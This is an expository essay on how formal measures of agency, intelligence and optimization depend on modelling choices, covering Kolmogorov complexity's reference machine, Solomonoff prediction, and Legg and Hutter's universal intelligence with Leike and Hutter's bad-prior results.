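# Representation dependence in formal measures of agency, intelligence and optimization

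## What it means for a measure to depend on its representation

Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophy have proposed formal measures of agency, intelligence and optimization. Each takes a description of a system, such as a program, an animal or a thermostat, and returns a number or a yes-or-no verdict. The result may describe how well the system reaches goals, how strongly it pushes the world towards some outcomes, or whether it counts as an agent. The person applying the measure must also choose which tasks count and how much, which outcomes to treat as different, where the system ends and its surroundings begin, or which programming language to use when measuring a task's simplicity. These modelling choices make up the representation. If a different choice gives a different result for the same system, the measure depends on its representation.

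The term "representation dependence" comes from work on probabilistic reasoning. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, apply it to procedures that give different answers for different descriptions of the same situation. Jaeger (1998), in *Measure Selection*, says more pointedly that the results depend on "non-essential choices of language and syntax". Most of the disagreement is about the word "non-essential", since people can agree that a choice affects the answer but disagree about whether it should.

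### Why the system alone does not fix the score

Legg and Hutter illustrate the standard set-up in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward each round is either a dollar or nothing. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout process are the environment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far, such as "always guess one head".

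Suppose an agent must guess how many heads will come up when two coins are flipped. With fair coins, the policy "always guess one" wins half the time, and "always guess two" wins a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the win rates become 18% and 81%. So we can score a policy only after specifying an environment.

A measure of performance over time also depends on how it weighs early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer about 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds they are about 900 and 936. The usual approach is to apply a discount factor, which reduces rewards more the later they arrive, but the factor must still be chosen.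 At 0.95 per round, the explorer's average discounted reward is about 0.21, below the other agent's 0.9, while at 0.999 it is about 0.94, which is higher.

A general measure has to combine infinitely many environments, so it cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives more weight to simpler environments. This requires a standard of simplicity, which is another input to the measure.

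Some of the measures use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action. For example, a lamp can have the states "on" and "off" and the actions "press" and "wait", with a press flipping the state nine times in ten. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also includes the starting distribution, the reward function and the discount rate in the MDP. Keeping the reward separate is convenient because some of the measures vary it while holding the rest fixed.

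A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can emulate every other one. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it as a machine that has, for each other machine, a prefix that makes it produce the same output when placed in front of that machine's input. The prefix works like an emulator that lets a laptop run old console games. Programs are strings of binary digits, or bits, and one rule for weighting them halves a program's weight for every bit. If a task takes a 10-bit program on one universal machine and a 13-bit program on another, the first program has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second 1/8,192, an eighth as much, although the task is the same.

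A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. Such preferences fix the numbers only up to positive scaling and shifting, a result that Skalse and colleagues take from von Neumann and Morgenstern. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 6 and 10, the agent prefers the middle one to a coin flip between the other two, because the coin flip has an expected utility of 5. Doubling every utility and adding 5 preserves this preference, now 17 to 15, but changes the ratio of the best outcome's utility to the middle one's from 1.67 to 1.47. The agent's preferences therefore give no basis for saying that the best outcome is 1.67 times as good as the middle one.

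### Invariance under a class of changes

A measure is invariant under a class of changes if no change in that class alters its value. In symbols, if m is the measure, x its full input and T the class, then m(t(x)) = m(x) for every x and every t in T. A weaker form requires only that rankings stay the same. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which two inputs have the same value if and only if some change in T turns one into the other. Under all of these definitions, a claim that a measure is invariant needs to specify the class of changes.

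The idea is old in measurement theory. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) call a numerical statement meaningful only if its truth stays constant under every admissible change of scale. If today's high is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the highs are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" therefore fails the test. Ratios of temperature differences pass it. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales.

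How the numbers for a quantity can be changed without misrepresenting it depends on the quantity. A head count can't be changed at all, and a length can only be converted to another unit. The Mohs numbers for the hardness of minerals can be replaced by any others that keep the same order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, because they represent only order.

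For measures of agency and intelligence, the relevant changes are mostly of five kinds. The first is relabelling, which swaps the names of states or outcomes. Jaeger's definition of a rule for selecting probabilities requires indifference to relabelling, so reordering the states and then applying the rule must give the same result as applying the rule and then reordering. This requirement is harmless as long as everything attached to the names, such as rewards, moves with them. If the states swap but the rewards don't, the result is a different problem, and requiring a measure to treat the two problems alike is a substantive assumption.

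Refinement splits one state, outcome or action into several, and coarse-graining merges them again. Halpern and Koller ask how likely an object is to be colourful when one knows nothing about it. The principle of maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the information allows, gives 1/2. Replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green", where each colour is a separate yes-or-no proposition, changes the answer to 7/8, because seven of the eight possible combinations include at least one colour. Jaeger gives a similar example about life on Mars, where the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when "life" becomes "plant life or animal life". He also records Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská's reply that the choice of the finer vocabulary is itself relevant information, and that an inference may properly respond to it.

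Reweighting changes how much each environment or outcome counts. Changing the machine alters program lengths and therefore any weights based on simplicity. Rescaling multiplies all utilities by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each.

These changes overlap. In a hypothetical example, three agents attempt two tasks, and the measure is each agent's unweighted average score. Someone then notices that the second task has two variants, on which each agent scores the same, and lists them as separate tasks.

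| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average over two tasks | Average after splitting task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Agent A leads before the split and agent B leads after it, although neither agent has changed and the rule is still "weight all tasks equally". The lead changes because the split lowers the weight of task 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, and A leads only while that weight is above 3/8. Under an equal-weights rule, then, refining the set of tasks also reweights them. Fixed weights avoid this if the parts of a split task share the weight of the whole, but then someone has to supply the original weights, and the symmetry that made equal weights attractive is lost. The conflict between that symmetry and invariance under splitting is provable.

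### The cube factory

Treating every possibility alike, instead of choosing weights, does not remove the dependence on representation. The standard counterexample is a factory that makes cubes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* adapts from Bas van Fraassen. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, we know only that the side length is between 0 and 2 centimetres, and the question is how likely the next cube is to have a side shorter than 1 centimetre.

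Suppose a cube's side length is between 0 and 2, and we want the probability that it is below 1. If length is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. The same cubes have face areas between 0 and 4 and volumes between 0 and 8, and a side below 1 is the same event as a face area below 1 or a volume below 1. The probability of that event is 1/4 if area is uniformly distributed and 1/8 if volume is.

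In general, a uniform distribution over the k-th power of the length gives a probability of (1/2)^k. Since k can be any positive number, some choice of k gives each probability strictly between 0 and 1. A k of about 0.152, for example, gives 0.9. Each of these distributions is uniform only in its own variable. A uniform distribution over volume has density 3L²/8 in terms of length, which makes sides near 2 four times as likely as sides near 1. A uniform distribution is therefore not neutral, because the choice of variable determines how it weights the possible lengths.

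According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes replied that a probability assignment is acceptable only if it is unchanged by the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one. Sometimes exactly one assignment qualifies. For example, if the sides are known to lie between 1/2 and 2, we can make the logarithm of the length uniform. The logarithm of the area is twice that of the length, and the logarithm of the volume is three times it, so both are uniform too. The chance of a side below 1 is then 1/2 whether it is calculated from length, area or volume.

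This is progress, but it has two limits. First, the range in the original problem starts at 0, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity, and no uniform distribution exists over an infinite range. Second, the invariance covers only powers. Making the logarithm of "length plus one centimetre" uniform gives a probability of about 0.42. A defender of Jaynes will say that adding a centimetre is not an equivalent restatement, which may well be right, but the argument is then about which changes should count as equivalent, and we cannot settle that from the probabilities.

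### Three degrees of dependence

In the mildest case, a change of input alters a measure's values but not its rankings. Potential shaping, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and Φ is any function of the state. When the discounted rewards are summed, each +Φ cancels the −Φ of the following step, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the order of policies is preserved. If Φ is 3 at the start, policies worth 10 and 7 become worth 7 and 4. The ratio of their values changes from 10/7 to 7/4, so a claim about how many times better one policy is than another depends on the choice of Φ.

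Representation dependence is more serious when it changes the ranking, as with agents A and B above. The choice of machine can do this in intelligence tests. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that there is no canonical universal Turing machine. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp favours environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog favours environments built from logical rules, and an agent of limited ability may be better suited to one than the other. Some comparisons still hold. Agent C does worse than A and B on both tasks, so it ranks last under any weighting of the tasks.

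In the extreme case, one can get any ranking of the agents by choosing a suitable input. When the input is a set of weights over environments, this is possible if each ordering of the agents occurs in some environment, because nearly all the weight can go on that environment. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports a related result for reference machines, that one can construct a universal machine to suit an arbitrary environment. When the input can be chosen this freely, the ranking is evidence more about the choice than about the agents.

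How much a method depends on its representation can vary with the amount of data. Prediction by program length can give any continuation of a short sequence, because for each continuation some universal machine predicts it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges this and adds that the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence grows.

### Relative is not the same as arbitrary

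Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments about such things as the system's boundary and what counts as a goal. They also call these commitments arbitrary, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument. A measure is relative to an input if it gives a definite answer once someone states the input. The input is arbitrary if nothing favours one value over another.

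A person's age has an arbitrary unit but a non-arbitrary zero point. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, note that the unit, years or months, is arbitrary in the sense that no empirical procedure prescribes it. The zero point is not arbitrary because it is the person's birth. Suppes and Zinnes test whether a choice of scale is arbitrary by considering whether an experiment could distinguish the scales. If the choice of Fahrenheit over Celsius were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish them, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

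Some choices that look like bookkeeping are not arbitrary by this test. For example, when two particles can each be in either of two equally available states, the probability that they share a state depends on how we count the arrangements. If we count the particles as distinct individuals, there are four arrangements and the probability is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If we forbid shared states, the probability is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first. We know this from experiment, and nobody could have worked it out in advance.

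Even if a measure of agency or intelligence needs a frame, the frames may not all be equally good. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), for example, explicitly defines intelligence relative to a chosen boundary and coarse-graining, but allows only boundaries that meet an admissibility condition. Whether the definition is arbitrary depends on how much freedom that condition leaves and what justifies it. Abel and colleagues leave open how to select a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory usefulness as a possible criterion, which would make some frames better than others.

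The choice is especially stark for measures based on simplicity because, as Schwarz notes, a language can be designed to express any given theory in a single letter. Either simplicity is always relative to a language, or some language is privileged. Schwarz thinks the second option is clearly right but says he does not know how to define that language.

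## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of reference machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. For a thousand random digits there is usually nothing much shorter than a program that lists them all. The universal machine on which we count program lengths is the reference machine. If U is that machine and |p| is the length of a program p, the complexity of a string x is

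K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Many authors drop the subscript and write K(x), as if the machine made no difference. They justify this with the invariance theorem. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the theorem to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a similar measure and indicated that the choice of machine affects it only up to a constant.

### The invariance theorem

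Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can emulate V, some string i works as an interpreter, which means that U(ip) = V(p) for every program p, where ip is i followed by p. Choose the shortest such i. Now take any string x, and let q be the shortest program that prints x on V. Then U(iq) = V(q) = x, so iq prints x on U. A shorter program may do the same, but iq gives an upper limit:

K_U(x) ≤ |i| + K_V(x).

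Exchanging U and V gives K_V(x) ≤ |j| + K_U(x), where j is the shortest interpreter for U on V. So the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. This bound is the same for every string because the interpreters don't depend on x. Müller gives essentially this proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* and calls |i| the emulation complexity of V on U.

Suppose i has 400 bits and j has 650. A string with a complexity of 8 million bits on U then has a complexity between 7,999,600 and 8,000,650 bits on V, a difference of less than 0.01%. But if a string has a complexity of 300 bits on U, the theorem implies only that its complexity on V is at most 950 bits, because the lower limit, 300 minus 400, is negative.

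The theorem also guarantees that some rankings are the same on both machines. If x is simpler than y on U by more than 1,050 bits, the sum of the two interpreter lengths, then x is also simpler on V, because switching from U to V can add at most 650 bits to the complexity of x and remove at most 400 from that of y. For any smaller gap, the theorem does not determine the order on V.

Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer stretches of a sequence, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if we fix the string first and then pick the machines, the difference between its complexities can be "literally anything".

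### A machine that prints one string for one bit

Müller shows how to build a machine that has a one-bit program for a string s, the result of a million fair coin tosses. An ordinary machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than s itself. The new machine, U_bad, prints s and stops when its input is "0". When its input is "1" followed by a program p, it runs p on U_nice.

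U_bad is universal because, when a program is prefixed with "1", U_bad runs it as U_nice would run the original. The complexity of s falls from about a million bits to one. The complexity of every other string rises by exactly one bit, since the only program starting with "0" prints s. The invariance theorem still holds, but the interpreter for U_bad on U_nice has to contain s, so the theorem's constant is about a million bits.

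The same trick can rank any finite list of strings in any order of complexity. The table uses hypothetical complexities for three strings on the old machine. On the new machine, the program "0" prints the coin tosses, "10" prints the digits of π, "110" prints the zeros, and "111" followed by p runs p on the old machine.

| String | Complexity on the old machine | Complexity on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
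| 100 zeros | 12 | 3 |
| First 100 binary digits of π | 40 | 2 |
| 100 coin tosses | 105 | 1 |
| Any other string of complexity k | k | k + 3 |

The three strings are now in reverse order, and all other strings keep their order among themselves. If the list has n strings, each string not on it takes n extra bits to describe.

A few bits matter more when hypotheses are weighted by 2^(−K), because a change of c bits in K multiplies or divides the weight by 2^c. For the 650-bit interpreter above, that factor is about 10^196. The ratio between two hypotheses' weights can change by even more, because one weight can rise while the other falls. For example, if two hypotheses have complexities of 20 and 25 bits on one machine and 28 and 23 bits on another, the first has 32 times the weight of the second on the first machine and 1/32 of its weight on the other. The ratio changes by a factor of 1,024,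 although neither complexity changes by more than 8 bits.

### Why sequence prediction tolerates the constant

Solomonoff himself used these weights for prediction. Let M(x) be the probability that the reference machine's output begins with the string x when its program is an endless series of fair coin flips. A particular n-bit program has probability 2^(−n), so short programs count most. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(xa)/M(x) to the next symbol being a.

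Suppose that the sequence is computable and that a program of K bits prints it. Call the probability that the predictor fails to give to the correct symbol at step t its error, e_t. The coin flips produce the K-bit program with probability 2^(−K), so M gives at least that much probability to every initial stretch of the sequence. That probability is also at most the product of the factors (1 − e_t), and each factor is at most exp(−e_t). Therefore

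2^(−K) ≤ exp(−(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n)), or e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n ≤ K ln 2.

This holds for every n, so the total error over the infinite sequence is at most K ln 2. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives this bound. If K is 100 on U, the total error is at most about 69. On V, with its 650-bit interpreter, K is at most 750 and the total error is at most about 520. Even so, the average error over a million predictions is below 0.0006 on either machine.

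The treatise gives a similar result for data from a computable random process. The expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is finite, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

Another guarantee makes no assumption about where the data come from. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss at each step as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the total loss of the predictor on U exceeds that of the predictor on V by at most |i| bits on any sequence, because the coin flips produce the interpreter i with probability 2^(−|i|) and U then behaves like V. Sterkenburg notes, however, that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This is compatible with the bound because one predictor can keep gaining on the other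 at some steps and losing at others.

### When the constant still matters

A limit of 520 on the total error does not constrain the first 520 predictions, because their errors cannot add up to more than 520 anyway. So when there is little data, the choice of machine can determine the prediction.

In a simple example, a sequence has begun with ten 1s and only two programs matter. One prints 1s forever, and the other prints ten 1s followed by 0s. If these programs are 5 and 12 bits long respectively, the odds are 128 to 1 that the next symbol is a 1. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the odds are 128 to 1 for a 0. The ten observations can't settle which prediction is right, because the programs first differ at the eleventh symbol, which is the one being predicted.

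A defender can reply that predictors rarely start from nothing, and that we should put everything already known in front of the new sequence. The treatise makes this precise with a bound that replaces the complexity of the true environment with its complexity given the data so far, plus a term for the number of observations and a constant. Its example is a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. Before any data, the error bound is about 693,000. After one full copy of the image, the environment is simple given the data, because the rest of the sequence only repeats that copy.

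This reply is good when the earlier data are relevant to the question. But complexity given some data also depends on the machine, by the same interpreter argument. If the two programs for the ten 1s fit the earlier data equally well, adding those data does not change their relative odds.

Müller says that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short strings, so one would like to eliminate the constant in those fields. The constant matters even more for a measure such as universal intelligence, which applies the weights directly to environments and has no growing body of data to correct them.

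### Asking for short interpreters

The obvious response to U_bad is that nobody would use it. The treatise calls such cases a "philosophical nuisance" and assumes that the reference machine is natural, meaning it has no strong built-in bias towards particular complicated strings. It suggests assembly language, the low-level code of a processor, as a fairly unbiased choice. Someone could design a language in which "print j" prints a long, complicated string, but that program would have to include the string when translated into assembly language, so the apparent saving would disappear.

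To turn this into a criterion, the treatise proposes that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. It also relies on a "short compiler assumption", that any two natural systems can interpret each other with a short program. If that is right, switching between natural machines changes complexities only a little.

But the length of an interpreter is itself a program length, so we need a machine on which to measure it. The interpreter for U_bad is about a million bits long when measured on U_nice, so U_bad fails the test. If we measure on U_bad instead, the interpreter for U_nice is one bit long and U_bad needs no interpreter, so both machines pass. The treatise calls choosing the most natural machine for this purpose "obviously a circular endeavor".

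Requiring machines to have short interpreters for each other doesn't remove the circularity. Suppose every machine in a family has the same million random bits stored in memory, where any program can read them. These machines can emulate one another with short programs, because the programs don't need to include the bits. The family passes the test as well as a family of ordinary machines does, so we can use the test to sort machines into groups, but not to decide which group is the natural one.

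The treatise gives two further replies. The first is that fixing some reference machine matters more than fixing the best one, since under the short compiler assumption the choice among natural machines has little practical effect. The second is that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines as strings, and that a natural encoding may be easier to argue for than a natural machine. The treatise does not claim that this solves the problem.

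### Müller's search for a machine-independent average

Müller tried to do without a privileged starting point by using the asymmetry between U_nice and U_bad. U_bad can easily emulate U_nice, but the reverse is very hard, so perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to emulate.

Müller therefore defined a random walk over all universal machines. After reading one bit of input, a machine behaves like some other machine. For at least one of the two possible bits, that other machine is universal. If both bits lead to universal machines, the walk chooses between them by a fair coin flip. Otherwise, it takes the one that does. A stationary distribution is an assignment of probabilities to the machines that does not change after another step of the walk. If one existed, he could use it to weight the machines and average the probabilities they give each string, and the result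 would not depend on any single machine.

A toy version with two machines shows why this looked promising. Let U_nice turn into U_bad with probability 2^(−1,000,000) and U_bad turn into U_nice with probability 1/2. In the long run, the walk spends only about 2^(−999,999) of its time at U_bad.

Müller proved, however, that no stationary distribution exists for the full set of universal machines. The proof constructs universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3, ... in an infinite chain. M_i reads i bits. If they are all 0, it then behaves like a fixed universal machine, which makes M_i universal too. Otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The chance of moving along the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M_1 has at least that chance of following the chain forever and never coming back. Since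 every universal machine can reach every other, it follows that the long-run probability of each machine goes to zero.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set goes back to emulating one chosen machine whenever a particular string, the reset word, appears in the input. If the reset word has 8 bits, the walk spends at least 1/256 of its time at that machine, so it can't drift away. But someone has to choose both the reset word and the machine, and different choices give different probabilities.

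Müller then argues that no set of machines could be the uniquely natural one. If a set has a stationary distribution, we can rename the strings its machines print, using any computable one-to-one renaming. The machines still emulate each other exactly as before, so the renamed set also has a stationary distribution, but the probabilities now belong to different strings. The same idea gives a second proof that the set of all machines has no stationary distribution. Renaming leaves this set unchanged, so a string and its renamed version would have to be equally probable. Since we can rename a string to infinitely many others, each would have probability zero, which contradicts the fact that every string has a positive chance of appearing.

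Müller gives a box of gas as a physical example. To assign its state a complexity, we must write the state as a string, and we could list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. Changing the format changes which string represents each state. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail because of this ambiguity.

The theorems cover Müller's random walk, but the wider conclusion depends on treating all computable renamings as equally good. As a matter of common sense, a renaming that swaps a million 0s with a million coin tosses seems to me more than a change of format. But a rule that excludes it needs a standard for simple renamings, and so a machine on which to measure their simplicity. Müller's later *Law without law* (2017) follows the usual practice of stating the invariance inequality and then fixing an arbitrary universal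 machine.

### What philosophers make of it

Sterkenburg treats the choice of machine as a form of the familiar choice of a prior, the probabilities one gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Solomonoff's predictors can also be written as weighted averages over a very broad class of hypotheses, and each choice of machine corresponds to some choice of computable weights, which act as the prior.

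Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. The same class of predictors results if the machines receive flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one. With a coin that gives 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a weight of about 0.35, far more than the 0.0001 of a shorter program of four 0s. On his account, the predictor is guaranteed to converge because it gives every hypothesis in the class some fixed share of the weight, and this doesn't require short programs to have the largest share.

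Sterkenburg argues that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff prediction for some universal machine. It is enough to design the machine so that, within the chosen limits on computation, it emulates that method and nothing else. Sterkenburg is replying to defenders of Solomonoff prediction, who often describe it as a gold standard that nobody can compute but practical methods can approximate. The advice to approximate it therefore gives little guidance until someone says which machine to use.

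Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a conflict between two standard defences of Solomonoff prediction. Defenders answer the objection that the predictions depend on the choice of machine by saying that different machines' predictions converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the predictions are uncomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. But these approximations need not converge with one another, so the second defence undermines the first.

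An argument that Sterkenburg adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that the K ln 2 bound, which made the choice of machine tolerable, fails for every computable predictor. Given any such predictor, we can compute its probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the predictor's error is at least 1/2 at every step, so the total error is at least 500 after 1,000 steps and grows without limit.

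A defender can still argue for a particular machine or approximation on other grounds, such as how well it predicts the kinds of data we encounter. Sterkenburg allows that such arguments may succeed, but says they look like arguments for a particular inductive bias, meaning a set of assumptions that suits some data and not others. He thinks it is more useful to ask directly which bias a learning method has and where that bias is appropriate.

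## Universal intelligence and machines that reverse its rankings

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives the weights 2^(−K) to environments instead of strings. An agent's score is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up so that simpler environments count for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities are computable and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which removes the need for a discount factor. Legg and Hutter number the environments in a computable order and define K(μ) as the Kolmogorov complexity of μ's number. No program on their reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

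Complex environments can therefore add only very little to the score. If chess took 500 bits to describe, playing it perfectly would add at most 3 × 10^(−151), so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with an example. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, but in this game the player is shot for saying yes to that note. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is doing what one would expect to work, given good prior assumptions, and they count the preference for simple hypotheses as one of those assumptions. The weights are meant to ensure that agents with this preference do well on average.

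### The order of simple agents

To show that the formula gives sensible results, Legg and Hutter compare four simple agents. The first acts at random. The second records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and takes that action nine times in ten. The third does the same but keeps separate records for each combination of the last two rounds, so it can learn to alternate between two actions when only alternation is rewarded. The fourth also considers the sum of the next two rewards instead of only the next one.

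A game with a playground slide shows the fourth agent's advantage. Resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, about 0.05 in total. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives 1/4. An agent that looks one reward ahead rests, except when it climbs by chance.

Each agent in this series can exploit more patterns than the one before, and Legg and Hutter expect the scores to rise in the same order. They acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change agents' relative scores. But they report that the choice among natural machines had little effect on the order of these simple agents, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. They suggest, among other things, limiting the reference machine's complexity, measured by its numbers of states and symbols.

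### Adding one environment to the mixture

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine what happens without such a limit. They use a slightly larger class of environments and discount the rewards so that every score lies between 0 and 1. They also treat the weighted sum as a single environment, called the mixture, in which an environment is drawn at random according to the weights and the agent then acts in it. An agent's score is its expected reward in the mixture. A mixture is universal if every environment has a positive weight.

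Their main tool is a short lemma about the mixture (1 − q)ξ + qρ, where ξ is a universal mixture, ρ is any environment in the class, and q is a fraction below 1. Every environment keeps at least 1 − q times its old weight, so all the weights stay positive and the new mixture is also universal. Raising the weight of ρ in this way resembles giving a one-bit program to a favourite string. An agent's new score is 1 − q times its old score plus q times its expected reward in ρ.

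Suppose agent A scores 0.7 and agent B scores 0.4, but in environment ρ they earn 0.2 and 0.9. If a new machine gives ρ a share q = 0.5 of the weight and scales down the rest, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.65, so the order reverses. It reverses for any q above 0.3. Even in the worst environment for A, where A earns 0 and B earns 1, the order reverses only if q is more than 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. A gap between two scores therefore protects their order only against machines that don't put a large share of the weight on one environment.

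In one example, Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight on a single environment, ν, in which the first action determines all future rewards. Action α leads to reward 1 forever, and action β leads to reward 0 forever. The mixture is 0.999ν + 0.001ξ, so an agent that starts with α scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001.

| Agent | Score in ξ | First action | Score in 0.999ν + 0.001ξ |
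|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | β | 0.0009 |
| Weak | 0.1 | α | 0.9991 |

No agent with a fixed first action scores anything in between. The agents choose that action without any information, so one would normally call the result luck. But Legg and Hutter's distinction between luck and intelligence relies on good prior assumptions, and here the assumptions come from the machine.

The same trick works against AIXI, which Hutter defined as the agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward in a mixture. Each mixture has its own AIXI, which gets the highest score that mixture allows. Let ν be an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after the first action that the AIXI for ξ takes, and 1 forever after any other first action. In a new mixture that puts a weight of 0.999 on ν, the AIXI for ξ scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different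 action scores at least 0.999.

### A machine on which actions make no difference

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine, every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the original program.

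For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.8 for action 0 and 0.3 for action 1. For a single step of this environment, the new machine has two equally long programs, one with the swap and one without. Either action therefore has an expected reward of (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. The same averaging happens at every step and in every environment, so an agent's actions don't affect what it experiences during its lifetime, and all agents get the same score.

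This machine has no program of m bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. The result also fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays fixed.

### A machine that enforces a policy

The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it works for agents with an unlimited lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, however bad, and a small threshold ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent does what π would do, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

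If an agent has followed π so far, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that has happened, so its odds are still 1 to ε in favour of ν. If it keeps following π, it expects the same reward under both. If it deviates, the reward is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever π's expected reward under the ordinary mixture exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal choice.

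With ε = 0.001, the odds are 1,000 to 1. Suppose the ordinary mixture gives an expected reward of 0.002 for staying with π and 0.9 for the best alternative. On the dogmatic machine, the alternative is worth only 0.0009, which is less than 0.002, so the agent stays with π.

An agent that is optimal for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Some computable policies score nearly as low as possible on the ordinary machine, because a program can store the first thousand or million actions of a perfect reward minimiser, and discounting means later actions have almost no effect on the score. If we make a machine dogmatic about such a policy, the AIXI for that machine imitates that policy and scores almost as low on the ordinary machine.

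Second, any computable policy π can score close to the maximum. On the machine that is dogmatic about π, the best agent does what π does for as long as discounted rewards matter, so π scores almost as well. Leike and Hutter note that "do nothing" can therefore come arbitrarily close to being the most intelligent policy by this measure.

### Why a harmless constant becomes harmful

The invariance theorem still holds for all these machines. If one machine can run another with a 10-bit interpreter, then each agent's score on the first is at least 1/1,024 of its score on the second. For an agent that scores 0.9 on the second, this guarantees only about 0.0009 on the first, which is too weak a bound to be useful on a scale that ends at 1. In sequence prediction, by contrast, the interpreter's effect on the average loss shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

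A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, and its errors shift weight to better hypotheses. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. After a million rounds of following π, the odds in favour of the dogmatic environment are still 1,000 to 1. Receiving any reward after a single deviation would refute that environment, but the agent doesn't deviate because it expects to lose all future reward if it does.

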